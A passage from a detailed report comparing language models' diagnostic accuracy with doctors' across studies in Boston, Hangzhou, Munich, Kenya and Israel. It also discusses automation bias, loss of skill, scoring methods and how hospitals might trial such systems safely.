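News reports of the study claimed that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in the newsletter You Can Know Things, that the study tested no emergency doctors. The American broadcaster NPR corrected its headline.

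Panthagani notes that the two internists did worse than the model at the two stages that emergency doctors normally lead, and roughly matched it at admission, which internists normally handle. She may be right that emergency doctors would have done better at triage. But the internists could also have caught up at admission because the record contained more by then, including other doctors' conclusions. Only a test with emergency doctors could distinguish between these explanations.

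Her second objection is that an emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, not to guess the final diagnosis. If a man with chest pain turns out to have heartburn, a list of five deadly heart and lung conditions fails on the Bond scale, although it may have been the right list to work from. She suggests measuring how often a model misses deadly diagnoses.

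Brodeur and colleagues came closest to measuring what Panthagani asks for when they tested an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, on written teaching cases. For 18 of these cases, physicians had previously agreed which diagnoses a doctor must not miss at triage. The model's lists included a median of 92% of those diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the share for attending physicians or residents. With only 18 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the model.

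The researchers largely accept the objection about the task. In their paper, they call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, thought the paper was careful on this point but the press release was too optimistic, because the release referred to "emergency room decisions" when the model had only given second opinions.

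Panthagani also objects that the model depended on the emergency team's work, since it did not interview or examine anyone or decide which tests to order. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, makes a similar point in Narang's (2026) interview, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He considers models very good at combining information that a physician has already gathered, but poor at examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning other people to find out more. He claims less for the study than the headlines did. In his view, it shows that the good results on written cases were not an artefact of that format, because they held up with real records. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* quotes him making the same point about "messy real-world data".

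The evidence supports that claim for short records from an emergency visit, but Rodman doubts that it extends to long ones. He told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less impressively with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. This matters for wards, where a patient's file grows every day. VALID's models were newer and handled some very large files, so the problem may have eased, but VALID published no scores by length of stay.

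Peter Brodeur, joint first author of a study of o1-preview, told eWeek in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. In his study, the model chose the correct next test in 87.5% of 136 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its plan was unhelpful in only 1.5%. But for one patient with low phosphate, the plan included about half a dozen groups of laboratory tests, several kinds of scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. A plan that long is likely to include the right test, and the scoring scale did not deduct points separately for needless ones.

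### Junior emergency doctors in Hangzhou

In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the cases of 154 adults from a Chinese emergency department who were admitted with internal medicine problems between January and May 2025. The models received each patient's history, examination findings, test results and imaging findings as text. Fifteen emergency doctors with three to five years' experience diagnosed ten cases each, which leaves four of the 154 patients unaccounted for. Two more senior emergency physicians marked the answers without knowing which doctor or model had given each one.

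The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 90.0% for the main diagnosis, compared with 77.5% for the junior doctors. GPT-4o and Grok 3 were also significantly ahead of the doctors, at 86.0%. Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model Doubao scored higher than the doctors, but by margins that chance could explain.

These percentages are easy to misread as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Each answer got 2 points if it was right, 1 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong, so the published accuracy works out as

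accuracy = share fully right + ½ × share partly right

The paper gives the share of fully right answers for DeepSeek-V3 (83.1%) and the doctors (61.5%), and the share of wrong answers for Gemini 2.0 (12.3%). The rest of this table follows from the formula.

| | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 77.3% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 82.5% |
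| Junior doctors | 61.5% | 32.0% | 6.5% | 77.5% |

(The paper also gives 86.0% for Gemini 2.0 in one place, but that figure doesn't fit its other results.)

The junior doctors were entirely wrong about roughly one patient in fifteen. Gemini 2.0 was entirely wrong nearly twice as often, even though it had a higher accuracy score. A hospital that cares most about avoiding such errors would therefore prefer DeepSeek-V3 to the junior doctors, and the junior doctors to Gemini 2.0.

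Most of DeepSeek-V3's lead came from cases that it got fully right and the doctors got only partly right. An answer counted as partly right if it differed from the correct one in a way that would not have changed treatment, or if it named several main diagnoses and one was correct. A junior doctor who writes "pneumonia or pulmonary embolism" for Mrs Adams gets half marks, even though that may be the most useful answer in a real emergency department.

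The gap was widest for lung disease. Among the 34 patients with respiratory problems, the doctors scored 63.2%, against 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 89.7% for Gemini 2.0. No model was significantly better than the doctors for any other group of diseases, although the groups were small, and the smallest had 11 patients.

The Hangzhou study counted the final diagnosis on the front sheet of the hospital record as correct, whereas VALID's panels could overrule the ward. The Hangzhou study therefore shows that models agreed with the hospital's final diagnosis more often than junior doctors did when both read the same typed-out file. It can't show whether the models would have improved on that diagnosis.

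The models answered in 6 to 14 seconds on average, while the doctors took six minutes. The paper's timings don't include the time researchers spent typing out and checking the files beforehand, so they overstate the models' speed advantage.

### What the pooled studies found

Earlier studies found, on average, a smaller difference between models and physicians. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to mid-2024. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy. They did not differ significantly from physicians overall or from non-expert physicians, but they were about 16 percentage points less accurate than experts.

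In the Hangzhou study, models outperformed doctors who were early in their careers. That result is better for the models than the average, but not surprising. The Boston result is harder to reconcile with the average because the physicians were fully trained. However, they were experts in internal medicine, and two of the three points at which they judged each patient were part of emergency medicine.

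The pooled accuracy of 52.1% averages easy examination questions with rare diseases, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, so it does not describe any particular model or task. The comparisons with physicians are more informative. The review by Shan and colleagues covered models from the same period and also found that professionals did better. A hospital cannot learn from either review how a model released in 2026 would perform.

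### Tests in which the model has to ask

In the Boston and Hangzhou studies, someone had already chosen the questions and tests for each patient. Hager and colleagues (2024), the Munich researchers, gave models less of that help in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to hospital with abdominal pain and had one of four common illnesses: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the bowel wall. The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose patients Brodeur and colleagues later studied.

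Each model began with the patient's history and had to request examination findings, blood tests and scans until it was ready to make a diagnosis. The researchers used free models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, because the rules for using the patient records did not allow the records to be sent to outside companies. The models diagnosed roughly half the patients correctly. They often failed to order the examinations that guidelines call for, and sometimes misread laboratory results.

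The comparison with physicians used a simpler version of the task, in which physicians and models received all the information at once. The physicians diagnosed 89% of patients correctly and the best model 73%. The models did even worse when they had to ask for the information. Changing the order of the information could also change a model's diagnosis, which would be a serious fault on a ward, where results arrive in no fixed order.

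Those models are now obsolete, but the Munich design is still closer to doctors' work than reading a finished file. Later systems that gather their own information have done much better. Tu and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model in typed consultations with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The model's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of them, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians. The physicians were not used to consulting by typed chat, which probably held them back. They also had no chance to notice physical signs, such as a swollen calf, because the patients were actors.

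Microsoft published a larger result in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose the next test. The benchmark turns case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The person or system making the diagnosis starts with a short summary and must ask another model, which has the full case, for any further findings. The benchmark also keeps a running total of what the tests cost.

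On 304 of these cases, the system was right 83% of the time, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% of the time when they could use textbooks and internet searches. The system was therefore 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. The 36% figure is more relevant because almost all doctors look things up when a case baffles them.

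Even that figure is low because of who took the test. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists and worked without the specialists who would normally help them with such patients. The journal prints these cases because they were hard to solve, often at a leading hospital with every kind of specialist available. In practice, a generalist would almost never have to work through 304 of them alone.

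Some of the cases may also have been in the system's training data, since the journal has published them. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this problem in their own set of cases from the journal and found no clear sign of it. The o1-preview model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is reassuring about o1-preview, but it doesn't show that the other system was unaffected.

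A second test of the Microsoft system used data from American emergency admissions, whose patients are much closer to the Munich hospital patients than the journal's puzzles are. The system was right in 80% of cases and physicians in 47%, 박 reports, whereas in Munich the doctors did better. The change between the two studies doesn't measure progress, because the patients, physicians and range of possible diagnoses all differed. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, which should show whether the result holds outside a simulation.

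### How far to change one's mind

Script concordance tests measure how well people revise a suspected diagnosis when they learn something new. For each question, the test-taker reads a short scenario and a possible diagnosis, is given one new fact, and rates how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). An answer earns credit according to how many doctors on an experienced panel chose it.

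Suppose the question is about Mrs Adams. The suspected diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and the new fact is that her left calf is swollen. An invented panel of ten doctors answers as follows:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

The most popular answer gets full credit, and each other answer gets its number of votes divided by the most popular answer's. An answer of +2 therefore gets 3/6, or 0.5.

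*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 750 questions of this kind. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by the older GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models did about as well as medical students but worse than senior residents and attending physicians. They chose the extreme answers too often and rarely answered that a new fact made no difference.

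McCoy also co-wrote the Boston study, and the two results are compatible. A model can be very good at naming the disease that best fits a whole file and still overreact to a single finding. On a ward, such a model might swing between diagnoses as results come in, although its final answer would be right.

A reasonable objection to the scoring is that the test measures agreement with experienced doctors, who may themselves react too little or too much. In the example, an answer of +2 loses half the credit, even though Mrs Adams did have a clot and the swollen calf was the decisive clue.

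Brodeur and colleagues compared models' and practitioners' estimates with probabilities from published research. In five primary care cases, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Their estimates varied far more than the models'. The o1-preview model performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, but on the test for poor blood supply to the heart, its estimates were much closer to the published probabilities than the practitioners' were.

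Models did worse than doctors when a panel of doctors supplied the answers, but at least as well when the answers came from the medical literature. The comparison based on the literature used only five cases, far fewer than the other's 750, and estimating a number after a standard test is a more clearly defined problem than interpreting a swollen leg. The models' tendency to choose extreme answers is still a concern, but the evidence doesn't establish that doctors are better at revising a diagnosis.

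### An 80% failure rate for differential diagnoses

The most quoted bad result of 2026 comes from Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. HealthDay reports that the same models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis.

The meaning of an 80% failure rate depends on how complete a list has to be to pass. Suppose a correct differential contains six diseases, and a model has a 75% chance of including each one, independently of the others. On average, its list would contain four or five of the six, which most doctors would consider decent. If only a complete list passes, the model passes 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails 82% of the time. If four of the six are enough to pass, the same lists fail only 17% of the time.

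The same list of diagnoses could score very well under one study's marking rules and badly under another's. In the Hangzhou study, senior doctors rated differentials from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the list included all reasonable diagnoses. Three of the five models had a median of 5, and all five scored significantly higher than the junior doctors. In Boston, a list succeeded if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it, regardless of what else it included or omitted. VALID's scale deducted marks for both missing and extra conditions.

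Rao and colleagues also ranked the models with a composite called PrIME-LLM. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, as the corners of a five-sided figure, and takes the area as the score. If a perfect model has an area of 1, the score is the average of the products of neighbouring corners:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

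A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.2 in the fifth has a plain average of 0.76, but its score is (3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.18) / 5 = 0.56. Some of that drop comes from multiplying fractions, since a model with 0.9 in every area would get only 0.81. The order of the corners has no medical meaning, but it can also change the score, because two weak areas lower it less when they are neighbours than when they are apart. The composite is a reasonable way to rank models, but it is not a percentage of correct answers.

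The failure rate measures models against an answer key, so it does not show that doctors would do better. A comparison would require doctors to take the same test under the same rule, and a rule strict enough to fail 21 models might also fail most doctors.

### Why the results conflict

The table sets out the main comparisons.

| | Models | Task | Compared with | Counted as right | Who did better |
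|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | o1 | List five diagnoses from the record so far | Two attending internists | True or very close diagnosis on the list | Model, clearly at triage, barely at admission |
| Wei and colleagues | Five, including DeepSeek-V3 | Name the main diagnosis from a full file | 15 junior emergency doctors | Hospital's final diagnosis, with half credit | Models |
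| 박, on Microsoft's system | MAI-DxO | Ask questions, order tests, then diagnose | Generalist physicians | Known final diagnosis | System |
| Hager and colleagues | Llama 2 models | Diagnose abdominal pain | Physicians with a full file | Hospital's diagnosis | Physicians |
| McCoy and colleagues | Ten, including o3 | Judge how far a new fact changes a suspicion | Medical students to attendings | Agreement with a panel | Senior residents and attendings |
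| Rao and colleagues | 21 | Work through written cases | An answer key | Depends on the stage | No contest with doctors |

The simplest explanation for the models' poor results in the Munich study is that they were weaker than today's models. Llama 2 was already behind the best commercial models when the study appeared, and systems that choose their own tests have since beaten physicians. The study is therefore poor evidence of what models can't do in 2026, because it tested software that hospitals would no longer choose.

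But progress can't explain the script concordance result, because the same o3 model that fell short of attending physicians there scored well above the ward diagnoses in VALID. The difference must lie in the task, the comparator or the scoring. Newer models may have improved at revising a suspicion, but a better score for final diagnoses doesn't guarantee that, so it would need a separate test.

The choice of comparator can greatly change the size of a model's lead. Reference materials alone raised physicians' accuracy on Microsoft's cases by 14 percentage points, which is more than o1's lead over the better Boston physician at triage. In Boston, replacing one attending with the other would have changed the human score at the second stage by nine points.

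None of the comparisons in the table measured the doctors who were treating the patients. The studies in Boston, Hangzhou and Munich tested whether models or doctors reason better from a written record. Recent evidence on that question favours the models fairly consistently, across three countries if VALID is included, and with different models, reference diagnoses and scorers. This makes it less likely that VALID's weaknesses alone produced its result. The other studies can't confirm VALID's claim about ward diagnoses because they didn't test it.

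The published results also come from older models. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, nearly 17 months before the Boston results appeared in *Science*, and Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in September 2025 and published the results the following May. Later models would probably widen the lead on tasks like these, where the answer is a single disease and the file contains the evidence for it. Their performance is much harder to predict on records that lack the decisive scan, or on questions where the best answer is that a new finding changes nothing.

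## What the results mean for safe use in hospitals

The studies in Johannesburg, Boston and Hangzhou scored models and doctors separately. On a ward, a doctor would usually read the model's answer and then decide what to do. The model's score is a poor guide to that decision because the doctor may not consult the model, may reject a correct suggestion or may accept a wrong one.

In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses 75% of patients correctly and a model 85%. Only the model is right for 18% of patients, and only the doctor for 8%. The doctor's accuracy with the model's help is then

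accuracy with the model = 75% + 18% × a − 8% × b

where a is how often the doctor switches to the model's answer when only the model is right, and b is how often the doctor switches when only the doctor is right.

| How the doctor uses the model | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at it | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Looks, but rarely changes their mind | 15% | 10% | 77% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 85% |
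| Judges each suggestion fairly well | 70% | 20% | 86% |

The same model can therefore add nothing or 11 points. VALID does not estimate a or b, because no doctor in it used a model.

### Doctors using a model on written cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half had their usual reference tools, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. Graders marked the physicians' leading diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

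The physicians' inexperience may explain some of the result. Of the 25 with access to the model, 16 had never used such tools or had used them less than once a month. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 without a physician, while the physicians wrote their own. Lack of use does not explain the result, since all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had consulted the model.

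GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have mostly found larger benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a model assess each case independently. The system then wrote a summary of where the clinician and the model agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources.

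*Large language model diagnostic assistance for physicians in a lower-middle-income country* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger difference in Pakistan. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI scored about 71% on written cases with GPT-4o and 43% without it. The difference was even bigger for German medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, who named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without. On one of the cases, 85% of the students with a model got the answer and none of the others did.

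Not every trial found a gain in accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, made doctors faster at diagnosing rheumatic diseases but no more accurate. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of this kind and found that clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

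The largest gains came where people scored lowest without help. If that pattern holds on wards, a model would help a junior doctor working alone at night more than a consultant. But the trials also differed in their models, cases and training, so this is only a plausible reading of a few results. All the trials used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the facts.

### Outpatient clinics in Kenya

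The largest trial with real patients took place in 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, diagnosed and treated the outpatients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model built into the record system. The model checked the notes as the officers wrote them and showed a red alert if it found a serious problem.

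Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the model group and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the model group and 9% of the others.

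The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the model. This is the trial result closest to what VALID measured, but the better notes did not clearly improve patients' health. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so the benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model's effect was between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

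Ward patients are much sicker than the patients in the Kenyan study, so a correct or mistaken diagnosis should matter more to them. The Kenyan result is a reason to measure ward patients' outcomes, but it can't be used to predict them.

### An emergency department in Israel

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of Rambam, a large Israeli hospital. For four weeks, doctors in one unit had the system and those in a parallel unit did not. The study covered 1,138 patients, according to *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026). Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no harm from the system.

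Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, a difference that chance could explain. SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, had claimed larger effects in *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* (הדר, 2026), with patients spending an hour less before admission and consultations taking 25 minutes less. He may have been comparing a longer period with the time before the system existed, but a parallel unit is a better comparison because it has the same seasons and crowding.

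Over the four weeks, doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% of patients to 30%. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. Tired doctors probably need a second opinion more than fresh ones do, so if doctors have to open the program themselves, they may use it least when it could help most.

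### Trials on hospital wards

No published trial appears to have tested language models' diagnoses on general hospital wards, the setting that VALID's results concern. The closest is a planned American trial in intensive care, MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, which will randomly assign 1,000 adult patients to care with or without a language model. The main outcome is a combined count of medical errors. The trial's registry entry lists it as not yet recruiting.

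Hospitals are adopting the technology without waiting for such results. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites a national survey in which 31.5% of American acute care hospitals said they had already integrated generative AI with their patient records, though not necessarily for diagnosis.

### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement should have corrected it. Qazi and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All the physicians received a model's suggestions for six cases, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The group given errors scored 73%, and the group given only correct suggestions scored 85%. Some of the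 gap arose because the group given errors had fewer correct suggestions to draw on, so the experiment probably overstates the bias. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The physicians had taken a course on using AI critically, so training did not fully protect them.

An earlier review of the Kenyan outpatient clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records. In 67 of them (58%), the recommendation was in the clinician's final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the same thing before they saw the advice, and those cases would not be automation bias. The review also found 118 visits in which a risk in the clinician's first notes had disappeared from the final version.

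Clinicians can also trust a model too little. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from their trial. The experts rated the model's output as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, but judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 716. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses involved ignoring some or all of it. At most 82 of those 521 could have involved output not rated safe. Officers therefore wrongly disregarded safe advice in at least 439 cases, which made too little trust a far more common problem than too much in this sample.

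Average scores can't show whether doctors are deferring to a model or recognising good advice. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing cites a test of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42% and physicians without it 34%. He suggests that doctors may have deferred to the model without realising it. But they could have got the same score by recognising good advice. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at the cases the model got wrong.

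There is little evidence on how to reduce automation bias. The obvious remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the model's answer first. Answering first therefore probably does little harm to accuracy, but the trial did not establish that it protects doctors from bad advice.

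### Loss of skill

The best-known measurement of skill loss among doctors who use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from working out why a patient is breathless, so the finding may not apply to diagnosis on wards.

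Nobody appears to have measured a similar loss among ward doctors who use language models. Senior doctors in Israel are worried about it, particularly for trainees, who might never acquire the skill. *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* (הדר, 2026), whose headline means "First interpret alone, then turn to AI", reports on a conference where they discussed the danger. Shelly proposes designing systems so that doctors must complete one step of each decision themselves (שחף, 2026, *בני אדם טועים יותר*). Both ideas are sensible but untested as ways to preserve skill. A hospital could test them by having its trainees diagnose a few cases without a model every six months and comparing their scores over time.

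### Four uses and the evidence each needs

A hospital could use the same model in several ways, and the amount of evidence it needs for each depends on what happens when the model is wrong.

| Use | Who checks the answer | Main danger | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review of notes | Quality team, after discharge | Overlooked errors | Comparison with physicians' own review of local records |
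| Second opinion on request | The doctor who asked | Doctor accepts a wrong answer | Trial of doctors with and without it |
| Automatic alert on disagreement | A senior doctor | Too many false alarms | Silent test on current patients, then a trial |
| Diagnosis without a clinician | Nobody | Error reaches the patient | Large trial that counts deaths and serious harm |

Retrospective review is the safest place to start, because a model's errors can't affect care that has already been given. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested language models on emergency records that automatic rules had flagged as possible diagnostic errors. Having a model screen the records first would have cut one physician's reading time from 24 hours to 12.2 while catching more than 80% of the missed opportunities. Missing up to a fifth of the cases is acceptable if otherwise nobody would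 have time to read any of them. The study recommends using models for this screening, but not for the final judgment of whether an opportunity was missed.

*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) offers hospital doctors a framework for asking a model for a second opinion. Its example is a 70-year-old woman with stomach cancer and heart failure, who is being treated for pneumonia and heart failure. By the third day she needs more oxygen, and her doctor is no longer sure of the diagnosis. Mrs Adams was in much the same position on her third morning. A second opinion on request suits such patients well, but it can't help when a doctor is confident and wrong, because that doctor won't ask. The trials on written cases are reasonable grounds for trying this, provided the hospital measures what its doctors do with the answers.

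There is far from enough evidence to support diagnosis without a clinician. Even VALID's best models gave a seriously risky answer for about one patient in ten, by the jury's unadjusted marks. Bassett and colleagues recommend using models only as supervised support. A trial would also have to be very large to rule out rare disasters. If a model diagnosed 3,000 patients without a fatal error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no events is about 3 divided by the number of patients.

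### An alert when models disagree with the ward

An automatic alert could prompt a review even when a confident doctor would never ask for a second opinion. Several models would diagnose each patient from the current file, a program would compare their diagnoses with the ward's, and a senior doctor would reread the file if they differed greatly. In VALID, Rouillard and colleagues found that expert panels rejected the ward diagnosis more often as the models' disagreement with it grew, which is some evidence for such an alert.

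Judging by the published figures, roughly 37% to 54% of such alerts on the Discordant cases would have been false alarms, meaning that two specialists agreed with the ward. The panels rejected the ward diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases they reviewed. Even if they would have accepted it in the other 239, that is 25% of all 539 cases. The Balanced cases were roughly a random sample, so the panels probably rejected at least 25% of those too, or about 35 of 139. That leaves at most 102 rejections among the 161 Discordant cases, or 63%, and so a false alarm rate of at least 37%. The rate would be 54% if the models' disagreement had carried no information, because the panels would then have rejected the same 46% in both subsets.

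That is a respectable rate for a hospital alert, but there would have been many alerts. The Discordant cases make up 40% of the 400 cases outside the Balanced subset. An ordinary ward also has more patients with simple illnesses, which are usually diagnosed correctly, so a larger share of its alerts would be false.

The next table uses invented rates to show the trade-off for 1,000 admitted patients, of whom 150 have a wrong diagnosis. The assumed time for a senior doctor to reread a file is 20 minutes.

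| Alert setting | Wrong diagnoses flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Senior doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 34 | 57% | 26 hours |
| Medium | 90 | 102 | 47% | 64 hours |
| Loose | 120 | 255 | 32% | 125 hours |

The medium setting finds 45 more errors than the strict one, and each extra error takes about 50 minutes to find. The loose setting finds another 30, at about two hours each. A hospital with few senior doctors might reasonably choose the strict setting, even though it will miss most errors, because the doctors might do more good by spending those two hours with patients.

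Workload also affects whether doctors keep paying attention to alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that clinicians overrode 12% to 38% of alerts in the four studies that reported a figure. Those systems predicted specific events, such as a patient getting worse. An alert that a diagnosis may be wrong takes longer to check, so doctors may dismiss it more often.

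The response to an alert may matter as much as the alert's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a hospital alert system that used a conventional prediction model instead of a language model. When an inpatient's risk score rose, the system called the rapid response team directly, without waiting for a ward doctor to react to a message. The change was associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths, though other changes in the hospitals might explain some of the fall in deaths. The system also relied on a team that was on duty to answer such calls, and no ward has an equivalent team to reconsider diagnoses.

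VALID's models also had the complete file, but an alert is most useful in the first day or two, when the models have less information and the clinicians' diagnosis is still changing. No alert of this kind can catch an error that the models and the clinicians both make.

### Whether to wait where specialists are scarce

The case for adopting models quickly is strongest in places like Soweto and Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues write that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, so better decisions inside clinics and hospitals could save many lives. The model in the Kenyan trial cost about 4 US cents per patient. If models do diagnose better than the clinicians on an overstretched ward,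 then patients who could have been saved will die each year that hospitals wait for ideal evidence.

The opposing argument is that the comparison may mislead, because VALID's models worked from files with laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports, which the hospitals most in need of help often lack. A hospital short of specialists is also short of people who can supervise. Junior doctors with no one to call are the least able to recognise a bad suggestion, even though they gain the most from a good one.

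Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year. If a model would prevent one death per 1,000 admissions, delaying its use by a year would result in 20 avoidable deaths. If it would instead cause one extra death per 1,000, using it for a year would cause 20 deaths. A two-month test before adoption would result in about three avoidable deaths in the first case, but could prevent many more in the second. This favours a short, well-designed test on the hospital's own patients over both immediate adoption and years of waiting.

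Waiting also does not stop doctors from using models on the wards, because they can use public chatbots on their phones. About half of American doctors already use AI to help with diagnosis, according to figures presented at the Israeli conference. If a hospital approves no tool, some of its doctors will probably still use one, with no record of the models' answers or how often doctors followed them.

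On current evidence, a hospital with few specialists has good reason to start with retrospective review and to offer its doctors second opinions from a model while it measures the results, but no good reason to replace its doctors with a model.

### Safeguards

A hospital can test a model silently before any doctor sees its answers. The model diagnoses current patients from their files as they stand on the first day, and the hospital stores the answers. After discharge, specialists compare a random sample of these answers with what the patients turned out to have. A good score on old records is not enough, because performance can drop in live use, as *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports for some of the systems it reviewed. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what to do if an answer suggests something urgent.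 A small team that checks the answers only for immediate dangers could warn the ward without invalidating the test.

Once doctors can see the model's answers, the program should ask for their own leading diagnosis and one alternative before showing the model's. For Mrs Adams, the doctor would type "pneumonia" and "heart failure" before seeing that the model ranks pulmonary embolism first. This takes under a minute, ensures that the doctor still does some of the thinking, and leaves a record of whether the model changed the doctor's mind. Doctors should be able to skip this step in an emergency.

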